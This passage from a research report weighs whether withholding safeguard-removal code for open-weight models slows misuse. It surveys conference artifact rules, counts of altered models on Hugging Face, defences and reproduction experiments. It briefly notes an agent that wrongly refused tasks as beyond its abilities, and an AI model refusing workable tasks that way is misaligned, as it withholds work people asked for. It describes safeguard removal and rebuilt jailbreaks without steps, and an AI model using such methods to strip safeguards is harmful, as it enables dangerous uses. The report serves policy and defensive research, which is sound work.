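The timing of a fingerprint matters as much as its length. Schwarz offers the archive's fingerprint to reviewers and companies separately from the paper, so ordinary readers have no dated record of it and can't rule out that an author altered the archive before computing the fingerprint. Printing the 64 characters in the paper would solve this without revealing anything about the method.

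Even a perfect commitment proves only that the evidence hasn't changed, so an author who invented the transcripts before computing c would pass the check. Someone has to look at some of the evidence, though not all of it, to learn whether it is any good. An author can fingerprint each transcript with its own random number, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs until one remains to print. For an archive of 1,000 transcripts, the author can later prove that any one of them belongs to it by showing that transcript, its random number and ten other fingerprints.

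A trusted checker could then pick 30 transcripts at random after publication and see only those. If the author had wrongly scored a tenth of the archive, the sample would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of containing no wrong scores. This would suit jailbreak and safeguard-removal papers well, since their results depend heavily on scoring.

### What conferences and benchmarks require

Security conferences increasingly make authors explain what they hold back. USENIX requires every paper submitted to its 2027 security symposium to include an "Open Science" appendix, in which authors must describe how to get their artifacts or explain why they cannot provide them. The organisers accept "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing, but they still ask authors to give the material to reviewers where possible. Reviewers must keep it confidential. Authors must publish everything that can be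 public before the paper's final acceptance.

For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX warned that it would reject papers whose authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. It gave zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has yet fixed, as an example of something authors might be unable to share. Under the symposium's *Submission instructions*, papers lost their acceptance if their authors registered artifacts and then failed to make them available.

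ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has similar rules. Authors must justify every artifact they withhold, and the organisers encourage them to supply a partial or redacted version instead. Reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate its central contribution without the missing material. One listed justification is "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely". This fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because releasing a method that works on open-weight models may always be premature.

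Other security conferences ask for less. ACM AsiaCCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* accepts either a link to the artifacts or valid reasons for not providing them. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors whose papers are accepted for 2027 to share artifacts openly, and NDSS made submitting them optional in 2026.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is more lenient about withheld code than USENIX or ACM CCS. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, reproduces the conference's checklist. Under it, authors may answer "No" when asked whether they provide code and data, and reviewers may not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. *DACE* released the code for training the defending model and a cleaned archive of attack strategies. A team with a new way to remove safeguards could probably keep its code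 private at NeurIPS with little argument, whereas at USENIX it would have to defend the decision to reviewers.

Confidential review is a small but useful form of controlled access because it lets a few experts inspect material that would be risky to make public. But reviewers get access to judge the paper and don't have to repeat the experiment, and their access doesn't help later scientists who doubt the result. USENIX has also stopped accepting replication papers for 2027, which leaves people who repeat experiments with one fewer place to publish.

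Requiring an appendix also works only if the requirement is enforced. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far language models get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Lee and Brumley released their code, test environments and the transcripts from public models, which is more than is typical in Happe and Cito's sample. Yet the Open Science appendix in their preprint contains only a template's instructions to authors. The release they describe leaves out transcripts from Mythos Preview, the then-unreleased Anthropic model behind their most striking result, and they would have had to explain why in a completed appendix.

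Happe and Cito doubt that rules about ethics statements will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders. USENIX, by contrast, dropped its requirement for an ethics appendix in 2027 but kept the one for an open science appendix. Authors must now explain a decision to withhold code, but they no longer have to analyze in writing the harm that releasing it might do.

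JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and defences against them, requires open artifacts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the benchmark, argues that malicious users can already jailbreak models because the code for most jailbreaks is public, and that developers can make models more robust by training them on the prompts. The benchmark's creators also sent their material to leading AI companies before publishing it.

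This argument works well for old jailbreaks on hosted models. It is weaker for a new attack, which wasn't public until its inventors submitted it, and it doesn't apply to removing safeguards from open-weight models. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, by contrast, keeps its attack prompts private.

### When details are available on request

Offering details on request could let authors turn away misusers and still help replicators, but in other sciences authors often don't follow through. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) reports on requests for data from nearly 1,800 health and biomedical papers whose authors had stated that they would share it. About 7% sent their data, and most of the others never replied.

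Requiring authors to share their materials may make them more likely to do so. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (Stodden, Seiler and Ma, 2018) tested the policy of the journal *Science*, which required authors to supply data and code on request. The researchers asked for the materials behind 204 papers and obtained them for 44%, so most requests failed despite the rule. That rate is still far higher than the 7% in the other study, though the two studies cover different fields and kinds of material.

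In the illustrative model of withholding, these rates can stand for the share of value that controlled access preserves. With a half-life of one month, meeting 7% of requests lowers the harm needed to justify a year's secrecy only slightly, from 8.3 to 7.7 times the value lost. Meeting 44% lowers it to about 4.7 times.

Neither study involved dangerous material, so the rate for safeguard-removal papers could be higher or lower. Researchers who publish these methods have good reason to refuse strangers, and some unmet requests would be appropriate refusals. They may also get fewer requests and take each one more seriously. No one seems to have measured how often they agree to share.

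Offers to share withheld material are more useful when they are specific. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley promises summaries of two withheld test tasks to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't explain who verifies them or how, so legitimate researchers can't tell in advance whether they qualify. If they are refused, they have nobody else to ask. Owiredu-Ashley works independently, so the prompts may remain available only as long as one person keeps answering requests.

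## Measurements of models whose safeguards were removed

Most downloadable models with their safeguards removed are on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. Three studies have counted them, finding 11,598, 8,608 and 3,471. All three found rapid growth, but it is much harder to tell how much of it published research caused.

### Three counts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe finding 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, though they did not examine most of the 700,000. They searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, then added models listed on other websites, which gave them 17,104 candidates by July 2025. A classifier labelled 68% of these as uncensored, using each model's description and its relatives, on the assumption that a model derived from an uncensored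 one is probably uncensored too.

A model can have the label even if nobody removed a safeguard from it. The most downloaded model on the list has almost 20 million downloads, and its developer released it without training it to refuse. Four more of the top ten are older models of the same kind. Those five account for about 50 million of the roughly 179 million downloads that the study's average implies.

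Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and 22 models labelled as having safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for the others. The researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, but two AI judges also rated the uncensored models' responses as far more harmful, so the difference is probably real.

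Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) looked for models without safeguards by searching for keywords in models' names, tags and descriptions. The search ran until 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories, which are pages that usually hold one model's files. Some of these may be models for interactive fiction that still have their safeguards, because one keyword was "roleplay". Sokhansanj tested 20 models that looked altered, and they complied with 80% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19% for five unaltered models. The selection favoured large, recent models, so the 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories.

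10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original uncensored models separately from copies. The company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 originals, meaning models whose safeguards someone had deliberately weakened or removed, and 8,164 compressed copies, most of them made to run on ordinary computers. No human checked the labels, so the error rate is unknown.

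| Study | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Uncensored models, including copies and models that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |

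The number of originals matters most for publication policy, because people can make compressed copies without knowing how to remove safeguards. The other totals are more useful for judging how easily people can find an altered model.

By any of these counts, altered models are a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public models on the site on 28 February 2026. 10a Labs' total, including originals, copies and merged models (which blend an altered model with others), is 12,182, or fewer than one in 200. Sokhansanj tracked 43 million downloads, slightly more than the 38 million for a single popular unaltered model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts downloads of about 1,500 open models at more than 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026.

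### A few accounts supply most of the downloads

In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts served 60.6% of the tracked downloads and 20 accounts served 85.8%. (The article's abstract credits the 60% to the top 5% of accounts. That would be about 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top 20.)

10a Labs found that at least 1,055 accounts had published models whose safeguards they had removed themselves, and 61% of those accounts had published just one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies of such models. The largest of the three takes requests from users and automates much of the work.

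Taking down an original therefore achieves little once others have copied it. 10a Labs points out that acting against the biggest copiers would affect more of the supply. But compression is routine work that somebody else could take over. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models still exist elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

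The concentration also affects how much an author can achieve by withholding code. 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, and thousands of people who could not have followed a paper's method can download the results. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this pattern, in which a few skilled people supply many unskilled ones. If the most active producers can turn a written description into working code, withholding the original code will do little to limit the supply of finished models.

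### Newer figures from the press

In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The technique edits a model's weights directly, so it needs no further training. The report, which WYSU carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), gives no source for the two numbers. It credits NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, with the related finding that models altered this way now outnumber those altered by other methods. NCITE's account (2026) of a demonstration it gave to members of Congress that April contains no counts.

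The number of altered models rose tenfold, but Hugging Face also grew, from about 700,000 models in June 2024 to nearly 2.7 million in February 2026. On those figures, altered models' share of the site rose from about 0.09% to 0.22%, or roughly 2.6 times. The technique was also new in 2024, so the count started near zero.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with at least one of three tags. That is barely more than NPR's figure, though it covers more kinds of altered model, and only about half of 10a Labs' total from four months earlier. Such counts depend heavily on which words the uploaders used.

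The Financial Times reported on a packaged tool that automates the technique, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. 10a Labs' figures imply only about 800 originals made with the tool by early March, and two more months at the same pace would bring that to about 1,200. The creator's total may therefore include many copies.

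The newspaper's reporters used the tool to remove the safeguards from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Alice, an AI security company that worked with them, had already run a larger test. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that altered versions of six models answered between 96% and 100% of 110 dangerous requests. These compliance rates don't show whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful.

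### Did publication cause the growth?

Papers, tools and new open-weight models appeared around the same time, and any of them could have increased the number of altered models, though the order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Publication or release | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | 42 new uncensored models in the month |
| July to September 2023 | Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two popular open-weight models | A jump in uploads after Llama 2 |
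| October 2023 | Papers on removing safeguards by further training | Another jump, which also follows Mistral 7B |
| June 2024 | Paper behind the weight-editing technique | |
| March 2025 | | 872 new uncensored models in the month |
| November 2025 | Packaged tool | 132 originals made with it in the month |

Lin and colleagues reported the growth from 42 to 872, which is a doubling about every five months. Their series includes copies and some models that never had safeguards, so it overstates the growth in safeguard removal. They also date the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, but that date is almost certainly an artifact. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) explains that Hugging Face began recording creation dates that day and assigned the same date to everything older.

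Hobbyists were altering models before most academics wrote about it. *What does abliteration actually cost* (abliteration is a nickname for the weight-editing technique) traces uncensored models on Hugging Face to at least 2023, when the developer Eric Hartford released one made by further training. The main papers on that approach came later. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, dates one to 5 October 2023 and another, which reported removing a large model's safeguards for less than $200, to 31 October. The growth in uncensored models had begun in April, so these papers didn't start it.

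The papers could still have sped up the uploads, but Mistral 7B came out only weeks before them, and monthly totals can't separate the effect of a paper from the effect of having a better model to alter. Sokhansanj links the jumps in uploads to new base models and the slowdown in mid-2025 to a shortage of them. Several groups also published similar findings within weeks of one another in 2023, so withholding any single paper would probably have changed little.

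The June 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues has a clearer link to what followed. Another developer soon turned its finding into a software library, and by 2026 the technique had become the most common way to alter models, according to NCITE research cited by NPR. This is good evidence that the paper changed how people remove safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it changed the number of models they altered, because older methods already worked and some users switched from those. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host such models.

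The sharpest change in any of the data came in November 2025, when the packaged tool was released, 17 months after that paper. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The paper's finding had been public for most of those 22 months, so the release changed only how much skill a user needed.

Even so, the tool can't explain the whole rise. It accounts for about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people made about 180 models a month with the tool and about 155 without it, and 155 is still about 75% above the old average. Part of that gap may come from growth that was already under way, which a 22-month average hides. Some of the tool's users would also have altered models by an older method if the tool hadn't existed.

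10a Labs credits the tool with expanding the number of producers from roughly 640 to over 1,055, but its other figures suggest a smaller effect. Users of the tool made 4.6 models each on average, so the roughly 800 models made with it imply fewer than 200 users. More than 400 new producers appeared, so many of them must have used something else, unless many of the models whose method 10a Labs couldn't identify were also made with the tool.

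Demand and better base models also matter. In 10a Labs' data, Chinese base models rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mainly because producers began using Alibaba's popular Qwen models. The tool's creator told the Financial Times about removing safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. 10a Labs also found that the number of applications built on altered models began growing faster in mid-2025, months before the tool came out. The company attributes the faster growth to a service that made the models easier to install.

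A paper seems to add less to the number of altered models than a tool that anyone can run, but that doesn't absolve the paper's authors of responsibility. The tool automates a published technique, and its creator didn't need the original authors' permission or help. Once a full method is published, keeping the code private can therefore delay a tool but not prevent one. The 17-month gap may be a poor guide to future delays because AI systems can now rebuild some methods from papers.

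A better test of a paper's effect would break down the monthly count of originals by technique and compare it with the total number of new models, for a year before and after publication. 10a Labs has much of the necessary data but reports only the average for the whole period before the tool appeared. Even with the full monthly data, a researcher would have to account for new base models released in the same months.

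### Defences tested against published methods

Defenders can also test their defences against published methods, and such tests have shown that several defences were weaker than they looked. Qi and colleagues' retests are one example. Hadley cites another, a May 2026 paper in which Kuo, Yadav and Smith found that simple attacks defeat defences against harmful further training.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising defence, judging by the joint research that the UK AI Security Institute described. An attacker who removes the refusals from a filtered model gets answers, but the model may lack the dangerous knowledge, and the attacker then has to supply it.

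Download sites are a poor place to judge whether filtering a model's training data works as a defence. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss, according to the Financial Times. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions have appeared since the model's release. Those copies show that people can remove its refusals, but only testing what the copies can do would show whether anyone has restored the missing knowledge.

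Filtering suits specialised subjects such as biological weapons much better than fraud or harassment, which draw on ordinary language skills that developers want their models to have. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtered models could also be "naive" and fail to detect when someone was using them for harm. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that other tamper-resistant methods may weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but they think it is too early to give up on these methods.

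Training models more strongly to refuse doesn't appear to make their safeguards harder to remove. In Alice's test, one model went from refusing every dangerous request to answering every one, and Orr saw no sign that models with better safeguards were harder to alter, though the test covered only six models and could have missed a modest effect. Sokhansanj found one possible exception, Microsoft's Phi models. Their share of altered models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% in 2025, and Sokhansanj suggests that their specialised training makes safeguards harder to remove. But the share could just as easily have fallen because fewer people wanted to use Phi.

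*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, introduces software that compares a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed. Developers can run this comparison before releasing a model. The researchers tested two families of open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and cyber tasks. The difference was greater in larger models, so the same published method can provide more uplift when applied to a more capable model.

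Few developers seem to test their own models with the safeguards removed. Hadley writes that no major open-weight release has come with a published attempt to remove its own safeguards. This claim overlooks OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, but it is close to what Casper and colleagues found. Hadley also judges that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly demonstrated a safeguard that people can't remove. So far, published attacks have helped defenders find weak safeguards and decide what to release more than they have helped anyone build a lasting fix.

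### Downloads and harm

A model's download count can be higher or lower than its number of users. Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone fetches the same model on another machine, and it hides or doesn't track the figures for some repositories. One person can also download a model once and offer it to thousands of people through a website. Even with an exact count of users, developers wouldn't know what those people use the model for, because they can't monitor downloaded copies.

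Many of those purposes are legal. People use altered models for fiction, pornography and security research, and some just dislike being refused. In the NPR report, the tool's creator objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable.

Applications are better evidence of purpose than the models themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended an altered model, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. That category includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of content that is rude but harmless. The presence of code on GitHub also doesn't mean that anyone used it against a victim.

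Lin and colleagues looked directly for criminal interest and found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, some with advice for beginners. NPR describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the packaged tool to someone planning scam calls. These reports show that some people with bad intentions know about altered models, but none documents a completed crime that depended on one.

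The counterterrorism group Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. These are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley, who directs the group, doesn't report how many involved altered models. Some may have involved only ordinary chatbots, which people have also used to plan violence. The group also tested 27 models, only two of which had been stripped of safeguards, and found that about a third of responses to terrorism-related requests gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Removing a model's safeguards adds less help if the model already gives that much with them in place.

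The number of altered models is also a poor guide to the danger, because most are small. About 41% of those in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a home computer. One altered copy of a much more capable model could matter more than thousands of small ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model with such capabilities, released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so an attacker has little need for a paper on removing them. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

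*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only slightly reassuring, because investigators often need more than a month to trace an attack. Court cases and seized computers could provide better evidence if investigators recorded which model an offender used, whether someone had altered it, and whether the offender had first tried an unaltered one.

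## Experiments: what can be recovered when details are missing

Leaving the code or the whole method out of a paper delays others only if they can't easily work out what is missing. Researchers have measured how well AI agents, and a few humans, can do this with ordinary machine-learning papers and software flaws. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on safeguard removal. The results suggest that missing code slows people down more than it stops them. How often somebody would rediscover a withheld method is much less certain, because the measured rates depend heavily on how hard the target is and how many attempts each model gets.

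### One hundred papers, with and without code

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Every agent could run commands, write programs and use powerful processors, and it received each paper with any released materials. For 34 papers, these included code, data and trained model weights. Another 33 came without weights, so the agent had to train the model itself. The last 33 had public data but no released code, so the agent had to write the code from the paper's description.

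The researchers fixed the targets before any agent started. From each paper they picked the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the central claim, and recorded its result. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images. When the target was a single number, the agent had to come within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% if the paper gave none. It also had to work out the exact configuration from the paper, and had up to 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

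Agents are poor judges of their own work, so a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run. It traced each reported number to the command that produced it and gave the run a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction, and an agent that copied the number from the paper got zero. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader counted 73, including some that the agents had not claimed. Three people also scored the runs without seeing the grader's scores, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the grader's.

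| Agent | Code, data and weights released | No weights released | No code released |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

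The highest success rates for any agent were 41% on papers with everything released, 27% on papers without weights and 15% on papers without code. Across the four agents overall, missing weights made almost no difference, and DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. Papers without code had less than half the overall success rate of the others. But the groups are small. The 15% rate comes from five successes in 33 papers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 31%.

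Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. A person supervising the agent could often catch that mistake, so someone determined to reproduce a particular method would probably do better than 15%.

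### Why the gap is not the effect of withholding

Researchers chose what to release with their own papers, and the papers without code differ from the others in other ways too, including that they take more compute to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the chosen experiments needed about 19 H100-hours on average in the papers without code and about 4 in the papers with everything released.

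Agents did worse on papers with more expensive experiments, averaging 4.8 out of 10 on the cheapest and 2.5 on the most expensive. They scored 0.9 points higher on papers with everything released than on papers without code. Based on the averages at each cost level, differences in cost alone would predict a gap of about 0.6 points. This estimate overstates the role of cost, because papers without code are common among the expensive ones and lower the averages there. Even so, a good part of the gap may come from the experiments being bigger and more complicated.

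Other differences are harder to measure. Authors who release code may also write clearer papers or have sounder results. The agents' makers may have trained them on the released code, which would inflate the success rates where code exists. Released material also sometimes misled agents, which lowers those rates. In 38 runs the main failure was measuring the wrong released artifact, and for seven papers a setting in the published model files differs from the one in the paper.

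Most of these authors probably also had ordinary reasons for not releasing code, such as lack of time or an employer's rules, and wrote the text as they normally would. Authors who withhold code for safety might cut details from the text as well, which would make the method harder to rebuild.

Salunkhe and colleagues also did not test the strongest agents of late 2026. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. It is unclear whether better agents would narrow the gap, because DeepSeek, the strongest of the four tested, benefited more from released code than the others did.

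Single attempts to reproduce a paper are noisy. In a much larger community effort, different teams using coding agents reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers they examined from another machine-learning conference, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Participants fully reproduced 266 of the papers, or 12%.

A fairer comparison would use the same papers with and without their code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took four papers with working code, deleted between one and five important functions, and asked agents to fill the gaps and reproduce the results to within 5%. The functions were short, about 26 lines on average. The best agent passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most agents almost never passed.

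Here the missing code clearly caused the failures, but part of the fall is simple arithmetic, since an agent that independently gets each function right 36.5% of the time gets two right only 13% of the time. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and a dollar's worth of model use. Agents also had to fit their work into an existing program and match its numbers closely, whereas someone misusing a method can write a new program and settle for a rough result.

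### What people manage without the code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the best-known human effort, in which Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%), about four times the best rate that any agent in RECLAIM achieved without code.

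The two rates are not directly comparable. Raff chose papers out of personal interest, and a sizable minority described well-known algorithms that others had already reproduced and explained in lecture notes. To count as successful, most attempts had to confirm at least three quarters of a paper's claims, but Raff accepted a 300-fold speed-up where the paper reported a 700-fold one. Raff also had no deadline, and the longest successful attempt took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Raff did not reproduce any of the papers that needed a computing cluster.

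A deadline makes a large difference to how many studies can be reproduced. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Seven of the ten failures in the data-only group hit the time limit. How well the code was documented didn't seem to matter, so even messy or incomplete code was useful.

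*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) measures how long it took to reproduce published papers. Of the 90 successful attempts with known dates, half took less than 53.5 days, but a few took years, which raised the average to 218.8 days. These are calendar days, not days of work. The figures also exclude failures, so a typical attempt would take longer. They come from one person working alone in the 2010s, and an AI agent that works around the clock could be much faster.

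If Raff's median applied to a safeguard-removal paper, keeping the code private would delay a capable reader by about two months, much less than the 17 months between the 2024 paper on weight editing and the packaged tool that automated its technique. But that tool's creator may have started late, and a tool that anyone can run takes more work than a private program that only has to work once.

Raff found that papers whose authors had released code were not significantly easier to reproduce from the text alone. This weakens the objection to RECLAIM that authors who share code generally write clearer papers, since clearer papers should have been easier to reproduce. The finding doesn't address the difference in computing needs, and Raff's papers are much older.

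The quality of the writing was a far better predictor of whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff reproduced every paper that took a single reading to implement, although the number of readings needed partly depends on how easy the method is. Papers that gave their settings in full were also reproduced more often.

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The replies may not have caused the success, since authors who answer may also write better papers, and Raff may have tried harder after hearing from them. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for controlled access, because authors who keep their code private could help replicators a great deal just by answering questions from people whose identity they have checked.

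### When the text is complete

Text and code can partly replace each other. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents given the ordinary paper and its code with agents given a fuller, structured record of the research, using the same 15 papers. The fuller record raised scores by about 20 percentage points on the papers that had described complicated training only in outline, but made little difference on two papers with good, runnable code. Kim and colleagues similarly found that their agents depended more on the text as more of the code went missing.

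Much of the missing knowledge can also come from outside the paper. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes an agent that repeated published work in computational physics and matched 76% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%. The rate is probably high partly because physicists in this area share standard simulation software. When the researchers added two short files of practical advice and a rule to consult them, the agent stopped refusing tasks that it had wrongly judged to be beyond its abilities.

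*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that agents rebuilt published jailbreak attacks from the papers, using the original code where it was available, and got results close to those originally reported. Withholding code therefore protects less when the paper describes the attack in full, so authors who want to slow misuse have to consider the text and code together when deciding what to publish.

### Refinding flaws in software

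Authors can go further and withhold the method itself, announcing only that a safeguard has failed. The closest experiments count how many known software flaws AI models find without being told about them. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, on 95 flaws in eight software projects. The models saw the files that contained each flaw, usually about 900 lines of code, but no description of the flaw or its fix.

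Each model attempted every task four times and could report up to five flaws each time. An AI judge gave credit only if a report identified the same faulty code, cause, conditions for attack and consequences. The best model rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%, and all ten models together rediscovered 85.

In May 2026, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) had reported a much lower figure. The study used six flaws that public evidence links to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted-access Anthropic model whose ability to find flaws had attracted wide attention that April. Three models each made three attempts at every flaw, and were again given the right files. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of the successful attempts, the model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 made one, and Kimi K2 made none.

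| | Simecek and colleagues | David and Gervais |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 95 that one company's AI tools had found | 6 linked to Mythos Preview |
| Programming languages | JavaScript, PHP and C | C |
| Length of the code shown | Typically about 900 lines | 518 to 4,461 lines |
| Attempts by each model | 4 per flaw | 3 per flaw |
| Reports allowed per attempt | Up to 5 | 1 per file |
| Flaws found by the best model | 65 of 95 | 2 of 6 |

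### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from how each study counts. Simecek's team counts a flaw as found if any of a model's four attempts succeeds, while David and Gervais report the share of individual attempts that succeed. Counted by flaw, GPT-5.5 found two of six, or 33%.

Programming language matters too. All six Mythos-linked flaws are in C, a language common in operating systems and video software. The middle-ranked models in Simecek and colleagues' test found 31% of the 45 flaws in C, compared with 81% in JavaScript and 63% in PHP. So the two results are close on similar code. Six flaws are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and the best model on C in the larger test found 62%.

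Models found more flaws when they made repeated attempts. In HoF-Bench, a single attempt found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts, and switching models helped more than repeating one. Twelve attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best single model found 65 for $128.

The Mythos-linked flaws were probably harder as well. Their files were generally longer, and in the larger study, flaws were harder to find in longer files. The flaw that models found most often, in the FreeBSD operating system, is fairly easy to see because the dangerous step is close to where the check is missing. Models assigned to look for four of the others never found them. Those flaws depend on rare values, or on how distant parts of a program affect one another. The models usually settled early on other suspicious code in the same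 file.

The choice of flaws in HoF-Bench may also have favoured the models. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, had discovered all 95 with its own systems, and the test software follows a simplified version of AISLE's design. An AI scanner is more likely to be able to find a flaw that a similar scanner has already found than one picked at random.

David and Gervais had a lower success rate even though they spent about $3.40 on each GPT-5.5 attempt, roughly ten times what the best model in the other study cost. The overall size of the search matters more than the money spent per attempt. Anthropic described ranking files, running many searches in parallel and checking the results repeatedly, whereas David and Gervais allowed three short attempts. Their rate of six in 54 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a serious search would succeed.

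Everyone who wrote HoF-Bench worked for or was affiliated with AISLE, which benefits if cheap models with good tools look effective. They acknowledge this conflict of interest and have released their data for others to audit. No human checked the AI judge, which came from the same company as the best-performing model. The flaws used in the test were already public, so some models may have been trained on them.

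The Mythos-linked paper reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it gives is for a version of Claude Opus 4 dated May 2025. If the identifier is correct, the single success in 18 attempts was with a much older model and provides little evidence about Opus 4.7.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) avoids one of these problems by using flaws that weren't public. It tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software on a real program and confirmed 265 security flaws. No combination found more than 60% of the flaws in two runs, and 14% of the flaws were each found by only one model. Duplicate reports in real software projects are better evidence of how often people outside a laboratory find the same flaw.

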